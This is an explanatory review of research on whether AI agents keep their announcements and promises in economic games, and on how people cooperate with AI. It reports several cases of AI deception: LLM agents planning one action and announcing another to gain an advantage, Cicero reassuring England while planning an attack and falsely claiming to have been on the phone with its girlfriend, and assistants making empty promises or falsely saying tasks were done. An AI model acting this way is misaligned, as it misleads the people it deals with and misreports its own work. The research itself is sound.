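Depending on the game, GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% to 96.7% of its announcements, Claude Opus 4.6 broke 0% to 61.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick broke 10.2% to 98.6%. Claude broke the smallest share in four games, Llama in the Tragedy of the Commons, and GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma. All three models broke few announcements in Weakest Link, as theory would predict for a game in which a promise can be self-committing (worth keeping if the other players believe it). Claude's agents kept every announcement in that game and earned the maximum of $5 in every round.

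Across the three models and six games, the agent had already privately planned a different action in about 79% of the broken announcements. For GPT-5.2, the figure was nearly 100% in the Diner's Dilemma but only 4.5% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, because there it usually planned and announced the same action, then switched after everyone had made their announcements.

In 22% of its turns in El Farol, Claude planned one action but announced the other, and then did what it had announced. The prompt may have encouraged this mismatch by asking agents separately what they planned to do and what they would say. The model also wrote its plans on request, so they may not reveal what drives its choices.

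### What changes over ten rounds

The first round of a game is the closest to meeting a stranger. In that round, all three models broke at least 90% of their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma and at least 89% in Public Goods, the games where they had the most to gain from a false promise.

Some models' announcements then became much more accurate. In the Diner's Dilemma, the rate at which Claude's agents ordered a different dish from the one they announced fell from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second, then stayed between 12% and 28%. But the agents had mostly stopped announcing the cheap dish and kept ordering the expensive one, so they still earned almost exactly $2 each, the payoff when everyone orders the expensive dish.

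GPT-5.2 changed in the same way in Public Goods, where its rate fell from 97% to 5%. By the end, its agents were announcing that they would contribute almost nothing, and they did as they announced. Claude's rate in that game fell from 100% to 8%, so its agents' announcements also became a good guide to their actions. Unlike GPT-5.2's agents, Claude's also became more generous. Their average earnings rose from 5.00 tokens to 6.07, which means that contributions rose from nothing to about two tokens each.

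Playing more rounds did not always make models more likely to do what they announced. GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma and about a third from the fourth round onwards. In the Diner's Dilemma, it broke at least 90% in every round.

### Broken announcements that hurt nobody

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama broke nearly the same share of their announcements, but in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned $2 each, while Llama agents did the reverse and earned $2.99, almost the full $3 available when everyone cooperates. Counting only broken announcements would make the two models look equally untrustworthy. The Llama agents also rated one another as untrustworthy, giving an average of 1.07 on a scale where 1 meant that a player "will definitely defect/lie", although their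 partners cooperated in almost every round. Yet someone who had noticed Llama's habit could have forecast its order almost perfectly.

A player can also end up worse off by not doing what it announced. In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, nearly all the Llama agents announced that they would volunteer, but none did, and every agent lost $5. Each could have expected another to volunteer, but copies of one model are likely to reason alike, so when one backs out, the rest may well do the same.

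### When different models play together

The researchers also had different models play together, and one model often earned much more than the other. In the Diner's Dilemma, a lone Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned $0.82 a round when it announced first, while the others earned $2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 while they earned $2.62. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, each earned about $2 because both ordered the expensive dish.

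*When Agents Lie* attributes Llama's losses to a mismatch in how the models treat announcements. On this account, Llama treats them as commitments and orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as non-binding and order the expensive dish regardless. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, as one would expect if the others' announcements misled it. It then earned $0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and lost $0.10 among Claude agents.

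Other results fit this explanation less well. When the lone Llama agent announced first, its order matched a majority agent's announcement only 52% to 55% of the time, barely above chance. In all-Llama groups, each agent ordered the cheap dish although the others had announced the expensive one. Llama may order the cheap dish more often than the other models do, whatever the others announce. When it announced first, its earnings were consistent with ordering the cheap dish in about a third of rounds with GPT-5.2 and half of rounds with Claude, if the others always ordered the expensive one. The result also reversed when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents. The Llama agents earned $4.38 and the GPT-5.2 agents $1.53, which neither explanation predicts.

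A gap in earnings does not always mean that one model is exploiting another. In the El Farol game, one Claude agent among four Llama agents earned $7.40 a round while they earned almost nothing. The Llama agents nearly always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home. Claude went anyway and profited without reducing their earnings. For the same reason, anyone who combines models from different companies needs to test that combination in that game, as the researchers recommend.

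### Games in which talk helps

Talk can help models cooperate even though they often break their announcements. Madmoun and Lahlou (2026) tested this in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, using a stag hunt played by four different models. Each model earned 10 points if all four hunted stag. If any hunted hare, the stag hunters got nothing, while a hare hunter always got 3 points. Hunting stag is the better choice only if there is more than a 30% chance that the other three will all hunt stag. If they decide independently, each must be at least 67% likely to do so.

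Without communication, the models never cooperated. When each could first broadcast a single word to the group, cooperation rose to 48.3%. A preprint of the same work, by Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), reports 96.7%. The published figure is half of that, so the researchers may have counted cooperation differently in the two versions.

Game theory offers a reason. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing here, meaning that a player who is believed does best by keeping it, and a hare hunter gains nothing by making it falsely. When a player loses by keeping a promise, talk may be less useful. The preprint also describes a public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another, and a player got back 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. Talk raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens. According to Madmoun and Lahlou, agents that signalled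 cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When players got back a full token for each one contributed, so that contributing cost them nothing, talk raised contributions from 55% to 100%.

These experiments measure whether groups cooperated, not how often individual models did what they had said. The same is true of the experiment by Lorè and colleagues, in which messages made four small models switch between their options much less often. With messages, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose by 26 to 30 percentage points in each of the four games, and average earnings also rose.

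Yet the steadying effect did not depend entirely on what the messages said. Lorè and colleagues used the histories of finished games to calculate how likely a model was to switch after different messages. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the partner's real message cut expected switching by 13 percentage points compared with no message, while irrelevant text cut it by 7. Presenting the irrelevant text as if it came from the partner increased switching by 8 points. For Falcon 3 7B, irrelevant text worked about as well as the partner's message. A model can therefore become more predictable after exchanging messages without treating its own message as a promise. Messages made play less stable in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, all with stories about social life or teams.

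### From AI partners to human ones

Games among AIs show that telling a model to maximise its own payoff can be enough to make it plan one action, announce another and carry out the plan. Researchers can also use these games to compare thousands of situations cheaply. The entire experiment behind *When Agents Lie* cost about $1,700 in model fees. But these games give no reliable estimate of how often the same model would break its word to a person, and *When Agents Lie* warns against using its rates as estimates of deception in deployed systems.

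GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements to copies of itself in the Diner's Dilemma, but it nearly always opened by cooperating with the people in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment. Besides the partners, the experiments differed in the number of players, the instructions and the prospect of future rounds. The prompts in *When Agents Lie* did not say how many rounds would follow, and agents kept little from one round to the next beyond their trust ratings and comments. We cannot tell from these results which difference mattered most.

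Developers have also released newer models since these tests, and the rates vary too much between models of the same generation to predict the next generation's rates well.

Human partners also respond to announcements differently than copies of the same model do. Five Llama agents could announce the expensive dish, order the cheap one and still do well, because they all did the same. A person who heard Llama announce the expensive dish couldn't tell from the announcement that it would order the cheap one, and would have good reason to order the expensive dish too. Llama would then lose money by cooperating.

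## What connects an AI's message to its later action?

Nothing in the design of the language model agents described so far makes their actions match their announcements, which helps explain why some broke almost none of their announcements and others broke nearly all of them. Two earlier game-playing programs have a built-in connection. S# chooses a strategy and then sends messages that describe it. Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, writes messages to match its planned moves but can change its plans after sending them.

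### S#: choose a strategy, then describe it

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) designed S# (pronounced "S sharp") to play repeated games between two players. It picks its strategies and messages from fixed lists and is not a language model. Before the first round, it uses the rules of the game to work out 13 strategies. Ten of them pursue five possible compromises, which range from fair to favouring one player. S# has two strategies for each compromise, only one of which punishes a partner who departs from it. The punishment lasts until the partner is worse off than if they had kept to the compromise. One of the remaining strategies learns from how the partner plays.

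S# then repeats these steps:

1. It estimates the best payoff that each strategy could bring, and sets aside any strategy that falls short of its aspiration level, the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable.
2. It checks which of the remaining strategies fit the last plan its partner proposed. If none do, it keeps them all.
3. It picks one of these strategies and follows it for a fixed number of rounds, sending the messages that go with that strategy.
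4. It adjusts its aspiration level to reflect what it earned, and starts again.

The adjustment in the last step is a weighted average of the old aspiration and the recent payoff. Suppose mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 points, and S# starts with an aspiration of 4 and gives the old value a weight of 0.6. S# at first rules out mutual cooperation, because 3 points is below its aspiration, and tries strategies that would give it more than its partner. If the partner resists and S# earns only 2 points a round, its aspiration falls to 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. After another such stretch it falls to about 2.7, so S# no longer rules out mutual cooperation. If it then picks a strategy that aims for mutual cooperation, its messages change too.

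Each strategy comes with a small program that selects messages during the game. Under a punishing strategy, S# first states the plan it expects both players to follow and threatens to punish any departure from it. It praises a partner who complies. If the partner profits by departing from the plan, S# announces the punishment, expresses pleasure while carrying it out, then says that it forgives the partner and proposes the plan again. Because the same strategy determines its messages and its moves, S# typically does what it proposes.

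Honest announcements can expose a player to exploitation, so Crandall and colleagues added two safeguards to S#. It stops sending messages when its partner repeatedly ignores its proposals, and it gives less weight to a partner's proposals the more often that partner fails to follow through on them.

### Playing with S#

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies in which 220 people played 472 games. In the first, a version of the program S# that could not talk reached mutual cooperation with people in fewer than 30% of rounds, and people did no better with one another. The final study had 66 participants and three games, including a prisoner's dilemma. The interface hid whether a player's partner was a person or S#, and in some conditions players could choose from a list of ready-made messages before each round.

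Exchanging messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Participants rated S# and human partners about equally on how clear their intentions were and how useful their messages were, although S# sent more threats and hostile remarks and people sent more praise. Two copies of S# cooperated more consistently than pairs that included a person, and even without messages they did as well as those pairs did with messages.

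Crandall and colleagues attribute this advantage to two human habits. Many participants abandoned cooperation after it was established, which almost always lost them points, and a sizable share broke some of their promises. The researchers recalculated the results as if every person had been "loyal" (never abandoning cooperation once it was established) and "honest" (keeping every promise). Pairs of people would then have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S#.

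That estimate assumes that the players would otherwise have behaved as they did, but people who saw their partners keep every promise might have become more trusting or more tempted to take advantage. It also combines two changes, one of which, loyalty, concerns actions rather than words. The comparison with real players was between S# with messages and S# without them, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit depended on the messages being accurate.

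### Cicero: plan first, but keep replanning

Diplomacy is harder to talk about with ready-made messages. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for territories called supply centres. In each turn they negotiate in private, two at a time, and then all reveal their orders at once. One unit can support another player's unit, so players need allies, but their promises bind nobody. (Some other Diplomacy programs can make binding contracts, as Kramár and colleagues (2022) describe in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*.)

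*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which combines a planning program with a language model trained on 12.9 million messages from human games. To train the language model to write messages that fit a plan, the team needed messages paired with the plans behind them. The orders players eventually gave were a poor guide to those plans, because players sometimes lie or change their minds. The team therefore trained another model on situations where players seemed truthful, and used it to infer which moves each message pointed to.

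During a game, the planning program predicts what the other players will do, based on the board and the conversations so far, and chooses Cicero's orders. The language model then writes a message that fits those orders and the ones Cicero is trying to get from its partner. Several filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or give away damaging information. In a sample of unfiltered messages, experts judged 93% consistent with the plan, compared with 83% when the language model was given the board but not the plan.

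So far this resembles S#, but Cicero makes a new plan every time it sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, it plays its latest plan, which may differ from the plan it had when it made an earlier promise. Its past messages still influence the plan somewhat, because the planning program gives a small bonus to orders that a human player would likely choose after the same conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues kept the bonus small so that Cicero could depart from those orders when it found better ones.

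Promises about later turns have an even weaker basis. Cicero's planning program supplies orders only for the current turn, and for future turns the language model relies on a prediction of what a human player would do. Cicero also doesn't calculate how a message will affect its relationship with another player over the rest of the game, so its planning leaves out much of the harm a broken promise can cause.

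In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who weren't told that one of the players was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues described it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledged that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

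### Did Cicero deceive its partners?

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disputed that description in *AI Deception* after examining records of the league games. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England its support against any such invasion. When England had accepted this reassurance, Cicero let Germany know that the attack could go ahead. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another case, a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, and it told a player who asked about its absence that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

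Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, wrote that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" an ally but sometimes changed its mind. Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero reassured England only after planning the attack with Germany.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *we need to talk about cicero*, examines that reply. Since Cicero replans after every message, it could in principle have dropped the attack before writing to England and resumed it afterwards, so that each message matched its plan at the time. The essay calls this reading absurd as an account of honesty, and argues that the effect on the other player matters more than what happened inside the program. Cicero's design allows another explanation. If the language model treated the reassurance as being about a later turn, it based the message on a prediction of human behaviour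 rather than on Cicero's own plan. To tell which of these happened, one would need Cicero's plan at the time of each message as well as the messages and moves.

The two sides also use different standards. Lewis's claim was about intention, while Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, whether or not the system has intentions. By that definition, a program that often abandons its promises without telling anyone could count as deceptive even if every promise matched its plan at the time. The girlfriend message is a separate problem because it was not a promise, and tying messages to planned orders can't ensure that statements about anything else are true.

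Examples chosen from game records do not show how often Cicero broke its word. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to count. They ran 24 new games in which two to four people, who knew that an AI was playing, faced copies of Cicero. A program extracted the moves that players committed to in their messages and compared them with their final orders:

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments found | Share of messages |
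|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Person to another person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this count, Cicero broke commitments less often than people did. But these rates are shares of all messages, including greetings and questions, so they don't measure what share of its promises Cicero kept. If Cicero made fewer specific promises per message than people did, it also had fewer to break. The counting program was also unreliable. When the researchers checked a sample, only 51% of the broken commitments it reported were real, and it had found 71% of those that existed. If it made such errors equally often for people and for Cicero, the true rates would all be about 28% lower and their order would be unchanged. But its accuracy may have differed between Cicero's messages and people's.

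The program also checked only for specific moves, so it could miss a betrayed alliance. It counted every broken commitment equally, although one false reassurance before an invasion can hurt a player more than many small changes of plan. The low rate is therefore compatible with the serious cases Park and colleagues found.

The people in these games marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, against 7.1% of those from other people. They also admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero (273 lies) and about 2% of their messages to one another (45 lies).

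Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its messages may have contributed little to that. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which some copies sent normal messages, messages about moves only, or random messages from old games. Compared with random messages, the best kind of communication gained a copy only 0.2 supply centres, which could easily be due to chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. This casts some doubt on Park and colleagues' suggestion that deception helped Cicero win the North Sea game, though people may respond to false messages differently than copies of Cicero do. Jonathan May, one of the researchers behind the 24 games, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous" and wins because it knows which moves to make.

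### Language model agents: where the gap opens

In a language model agent, the same model reasons, writes the message and picks the move, each time by generating text, so a mismatch can arise at several points. The model may decide one thing in its reasoning and state another in its message, or state a decision and then make a different move.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) used poker to measure the step from reasoning to decision separately from the step from decision to action. Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner, each played 200 hands against copies of themselves. Some of the agents had to reason about their hand, write their decision on a labelled line (fold, check, call or raise) and then give the action in a format the poker program could read. The action contradicted the labelled decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude,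 1.8% for Gemini and 1.4% for DeepSeek.

The measured mismatch rate depended heavily on the method used to identify the model's decision. When a simple program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" instead of using the labelled line, the apparent mismatch rose to 26% for Claude and 22% for Gemini. The program often recorded an option that the model had mentioned but rejected. Researchers who extract promises from free conversation face the same difficulty, as the errors in the Diplomacy count show.

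More errors occurred between the models' reasoning and their decisions. In a further test, the models had to write down their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the share of the final pot that they would have to pay to stay in) and a rule for deciding: fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than five percentage points above them, and otherwise call (match the current bet). In one case, Claude estimated a 42% chance of winning and pot odds of 16.7%, then restated the rule, under which it should have raised. It called instead because its hand was only of "marginal strength".

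Claude misapplied its own stated rule in 11% of its decisions, almost always on the cautious side, and DeepSeek did so in 3%. Telling Claude to apply the rule mechanically halved its rate. A model's stated reasons can therefore be a worse guide to its action than the decision it states at the end.

The close match between decision and action is a good sign of competence, but it doesn't show that models keep promises. The model wrote the labelled decision just before acting, not as a message to another player, and had nothing to gain from departing from it. In *When Agents Lie*, by contrast, agents made public announcements that could influence others, and most of the announcements they broke already contradicted their private plans. Together, the two studies suggest that a model's private decision usually predicts its action better than what it tells a partner.

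### Promises that the AI cannot keep

A promise is insincere if the speaker doesn't plan to keep it when making it. It is unfulfillable if the speaker couldn't keep it regardless of its plans. A promise can also be sincere and possible when made but abandoned later. Cicero's developers describe its changes of plan this way. The partner may lose the same amount in every case, but the remedies differ. Better incentives might stop an AI from making insincere promises, but they can't enable it to act when it isn't running.

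*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied promises that AI assistants can't keep. An ordinary chatbot runs only when the user writes to it, so if it says "I'll remind you tomorrow" and has no scheduling tool, no reminder will come. A promise can also be empty because the AI lacks an ability, such as remembering past conversations or sending email, or because it depends on someone the AI can't instruct, as in "A colleague will call you back".

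The researchers gave four small open-weight models 293 requests for reminders, later messages and similar services. When the models had no tools and no information about what they could do after the conversation, they failed in 45.9% of responses. They made an empty promise in 37.2% and falsely reported having already done something in 8.7%. In another 41.2%, they properly declined or told the user how to get the result another way. Another AI model labelled the responses, and human checks suggested it counted some acceptable answers as failures. Even on the least favourable reading of those checks, at least 31.5% of the responses were failures. The models failed less often on requests that people had really made to voice assistants (26.2%) than on ones the researchers wrote from templates (51.7%).

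A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of responses in the same conditions, though as the judge it graded its own answers. Empty promises therefore seem to be mainly a problem with smaller models, which many services still use.

Giving a model the right tool makes the promise possible, but the model still has to use it. When the small models had a scheduler, their failure rate fell to 14.8%. Yet in 7.6% of the promises that needed a tool, they said that they would do something later and never scheduled it. Three remedies had different effects:

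| Remedy | Change in failures, no tools | Change in failures, with a scheduler | Change in wrongful refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model what it can do after replying | −20.9 points | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also instruct it to use its tools or say no | −40.6 points | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 points | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The changes are in percentage points, and a wrongful refusal means turning down a request the model could have carried out. Rewriting worked best because it removed promises the model had not backed with a tool, but it did not make the model schedule anything.

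Tang and colleagues did not test games, but the same problem can arise there. An agent might promise to repay a favour in the next game even though it keeps no memory between games. It might threaten to punish a particular player next round even though its input will no longer include what that player did. If a researcher then records a broken promise, the experiment's set-up may have caused it, and it may be poor evidence of how willing the model is to cooperate.

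### How much the listener learns

S#'s messages are informative because its strategies come with different proposals. It proposes cooperation when following a fair strategy and a higher payoff for itself when following a selfish one. Its silence can be informative too, since it tends to stop talking when its partner has been ignoring its proposals. But a person sees only the messages, not the program. If a designer attached "Let's cooperate" to every strategy, the opening message could look the same but wouldn't show which strategy S# was using.

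Cicero's messages are most informative about the current turn, and they become less informative as the conversation goes on. If a message matches the plan exactly, and each later message to or from any player has a 5% chance of changing the promised order, the order will still be in place about 60% of the time after ten more messages (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, so it had many occasions to change its plans. A specific promise made just before the deadline is therefore more reliable than the same promise made earlier. Friendly talk that mentions no orders is a weak sign of safety, because one of Cicero's filters removes messages that would reveal a planned attack.

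A language model can write any message whatever its plan, so the listener can't tell from the agent's design alone how informative a promise is. The agents in *When Agents Lie* settled on a plan before they spoke and still often announced something else. S# avoids this problem because its program derives the message from the strategy. With a language model, the listener has to rely on how the same model has behaved in similar games and under similar instructions. If a promise depends on memory or on acting later, the listener may learn more from a list of the agent's tools than from the promise.

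## Do people cooperate more with an AI they can talk to?

In an experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, people who chatted with GPT-5.2 before playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated in 84% of rounds, compared with 49% for people who played without chatting. This is strong evidence that talking helps people cooperate with an AI. The rate without chat was low even though GPT-5.2 nearly always started by cooperating. Experiments without any conversation help explain why people hold back.

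### Playing in silence

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, measured the machine penalty in an online experiment with 2,905 people. Participants played five short games without talking, and in some pairs ChatGPT took over one player's decision. In most versions of the experiment, the other player made two choices, one to apply if a person had decided and one to apply if ChatGPT had. The table shows the percentage of participants who made each choice:

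| Choice | Facing a person | Facing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the partner (trust game) | 74 | 62 |
| Cooperate (prisoner's dilemma) | 56 | 49 |
| Cooperate (stag hunt) | 76 | 70 |
| Pick the most common option (a game of matching choices) | 69 | 60 |

ChatGPT was playing on behalf of a real participant, who received the earnings, so the penalty appears even when it causes a person to lose money. On an index combining all the games, the penalty was 0.08 when that person had chosen to hand the decision to ChatGPT and 0.04 when the computer had assigned the decision to ChatGPT at random.

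Part of this penalty comes from doubt that the AI will cooperate. Participants rated the AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4). *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so participants were wrong to doubt it there. The stag hunt result also points to doubt, because a player who is sure that the AI will hunt stag earns most by doing the same.

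The penalty disappeared when participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT had made the decision. They behaved much as they did towards people, even though they expected others to hand decisions to ChatGPT, so merely suspecting that the partner might be a machine was not enough to reduce cooperation. Players in that condition handed 41% of their decisions to ChatGPT.

### Exploitation or disbelief?

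A person might defect on a machine because they doubt that it will cooperate, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to profit from that. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these explanations in *Algorithm exploitation*, the American experiment compared with Japan earlier. Second movers in the trust game shared far less often with a machine than with a person, even though they knew it had already cooperated. Beforehand, 83% had predicted that the machine would cooperate, compared with 79% for a human partner.

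For games where both players choose at once, the evidence comes from comparing the prisoner's dilemma with Chicken. Someone who doubts that their partner will cooperate has good reason to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but a reason to cooperate in Chicken. In the version of Chicken that Karpus and colleagues used, both players got 70 points if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator 20. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 20 + 50*p* points on average and defecting earns 100*p*, so cooperating is better whenever *p* is below 40%.

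If people simply expected less cooperation from machines, they should have cooperated less with them in the prisoner's dilemma and, if anything, more in Chicken. They cooperated less in both:

| | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |

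The differences in expectations were small enough to be due to chance. Among Chicken players who expected the other player to cooperate, 73% cooperated with a person and 57% with the AI.

Most people took advantage of the AI when doing so earned them more points, but did not give up points merely to outscore it. The stag hunt tests this because a player who hunts hare while the partner hunts stag outscores the partner but earns only 50 points instead of 100. In that game, 86% of players cooperated with a person and 80% with the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Among players who predicted that their partner would cooperate, the rates were 98% and 91%. Karpus and colleagues attribute that drop to players being less confident in their prediction about the AI.

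The evidence for exploitation is much stronger in the trust game than in the prisoner's dilemma or Chicken. In those two games, the differences in overall cooperation were statistically significant at the usual 5% level only because the researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in one direction. Two-sided tests would have put both p-values at or just above 5%. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, also found people defecting on a machine that they expected to cooperate, in a laboratory prisoner's dilemma where the machine played on behalf of a person.

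Guilt may explain part of the difference. Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner felt guilty if the partner was a person but not if it was an AI. In the later comparison, Karpus and colleagues found that Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The analysis was exploratory, and participants rated their guilt after seeing the outcome, so we can't conclude from the ratings that a lack of guilt led people to exploit the AI.

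Not every experiment finds exploitation. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), nearly half of the participants in a prisoner's dilemma expected their partner to cooperate and cooperated themselves, while only about 10 to 20% expected cooperation and defected. The pattern was similar whether the partner was labeled "human" or "AI", and mutual cooperation was slightly more common with the AI. That means roughly 70 to 80% of the people who expected cooperation also cooperated, compared with 54% of the Americans who faced an AI in the 2021 experiment. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) calls the machine penalty a recurrent finding but concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

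### One chat before the game

Anwar and Georgalos had each of their 234 participants play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, 30 rounds in all. One group played against GPT-5.2 in silence. Another group chatted with it once before each game, and a third chatted with it before every round. The fourth group chatted before every round with another person. GPT-5.2 started each game with no memory of the previous ones, so a person could not build up a reputation with it from one game to the next. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which participants cooperated:

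| Partner and chat | First rounds | Later rounds | All rounds | All rounds of the last three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 58 | 46 | 49 | 55 |
| AI, one chat before each game | 92 | 82 | 84 | 84 |
| AI, chat before every round | 89 | 83 | 85 | 83 |
| Person, chat before every round | 83 | 74 | 76 | 80 |

A single chat raised cooperation by 35 percentage points. Chatting before every round added only another 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

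People cooperated 8.4 points more with the AI than with another person when they could chat before every round. The p-value was 0.051, so a gap at least this large would appear about 5% of the time if the partner's identity made no difference. The range calculated from that p-value runs from no difference to about 17 points more cooperation with the AI. People are therefore unlikely to cooperate much less with an AI than with a person when they can chat before every round.

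As people gained experience, the gap narrowed from about 11 points over the first four games to 3 points over the last three, because cooperation between people rose while cooperation with the AI did not. The plausible range for the last three games runs from about 7 points less cooperation with the AI to 13 points more, which includes a penalty as large as the one Dvorak and colleagues found in their silent prisoner's dilemma.

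When people couldn't talk to the AI, they were usually the first to defect. They defected on their first move in 42% of games, while the AI did so in at most 2%. When people could chat with the AI before the game, they defected on fewer than 10% of their first moves.

### Why one chat may be enough

A person who believes the AI's promise can profit by defecting in a single game, but usually not in a repeated one. GPT-5.2 mostly played in a way that resembled tit-for-tat or grim trigger. By the earlier calculations, a person facing either strategy earns more by cooperating throughout than by defecting, so even a selfish person who knows how the AI will respond should cooperate.

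People playing in silence had to learn this from experience instead of from the chat. Some of their early defections may have been attempts to exploit their partner, but others may have been the cautious tests described earlier, to see whether the partner would forgive them. Cooperation in the silent condition rose from about 46% in the first four games to 55% in the last three, which suggests that some people did learn it.

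In 98% of the chats before a game, the AI stated a rule for how it would play, such as copying the person's last move. People stated a rule in only 21% of those chats. When two people played each other, 97% of their turns in the chat contained no identifiable rule, yet they still cooperated most of the time. People can evidently reach an understanding without stating a strategy, perhaps because they assume the other person thinks as they do.

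Anwar and Georgalos offer a similar reason why chatting in every round added so little. Talking during a game is most useful for repairing cooperation after someone defects, and there is little to repair when the AI starts by cooperating and seldom defects first.

Another experiment suggests that the AI must also do what it proposes. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60 to 80% of participants proposed, committed to and chose cooperation when their partner had proposed cooperation and kept its commitment across rounds, whether the partner was human or AI. Participants cooperated less with AI partners that did not cooperate.

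### Who kept their promises

Anwar and Georgalos report that players almost always kept their promises to cooperate. When players had promised to cooperate if their partner did, and the game was just starting or the partner had met the condition, they cooperated 94% of the time after a single chat and 98% of the time when they chatted every round. Anwar and Georgalos take this as evidence that people feel bound by their promises, even promises made to a machine.

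The percentages combine promises by people and by the AI, but the AI made nearly all of the promises. Of the 441 conditional promises in the single-chat condition, the AI made about 418 and people made about 23. Even if people had broken all of theirs, the combined figure would still have been about 94%. In the other condition, people made only about 10 of the 520. The percentages are therefore good evidence that GPT-5.2 did what it said, but almost no evidence of whether people did.

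When players could chat before each round, the AI followed its stated rule in 605 of the 655 cases that the researchers could check, or 92%. People followed theirs in 22 of 26 cases, which the researchers consider too few to support conclusions. These counts come from a separate breakdown that covers every kind of stated rule, including threats to punish, which players carried out much less reliably than promises to cooperate.

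Plain promises, such as "I'll choose A", were more common among people, who made them in 39% of their single chats with the AI. But the people who made no promise cooperated almost as reliably. The published totals imply that at least 92% of them cooperated in the first round, so knowing who had promised could have improved a forecast of people's behaviour only slightly.

When people chatted before every round, they made promises in 27% of their turns with the AI, compared with 45% with another person. The only direct measure of how people treated their own promises comes from the human pairs, who cooperated 85% of the time after making a promise and 78% of the time after sending a message without one, a gap that could be due to chance. Chat clearly affected cooperation in this experiment, but there is little evidence that people's own promises caused the effect.

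### What else could explain the result

The silent group differed from the others in other ways besides the lack of chat. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, covers 126 people who chatted with the AI in Lancaster. The October version adds the silent condition, the human partners and a second laboratory in Birmingham, so the new conditions appear to have been run later and partly with a different pool of students. These differences might explain several points of the 35-point effect, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

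They matter much more for the comparison between the AI and a human partner, where the gap was only 8.4 points. People also had more time to chat with the AI than with another person, to allow for the model's reply time, and could use the extra time to reach an agreement.

GPT-5.2 also nearly always opened with cooperation, while people facing another person did so in 83% of games. A participant who only responded to their partner's moves would have cooperated more with the AI for that reason alone. Karpus and colleagues avoided this problem by making their machine cooperate exactly as often as people did. In the experiment with GPT-5.2, people might have been less willing to cooperate with a machine and still cooperated more with the AI because it was a more cooperative partner.

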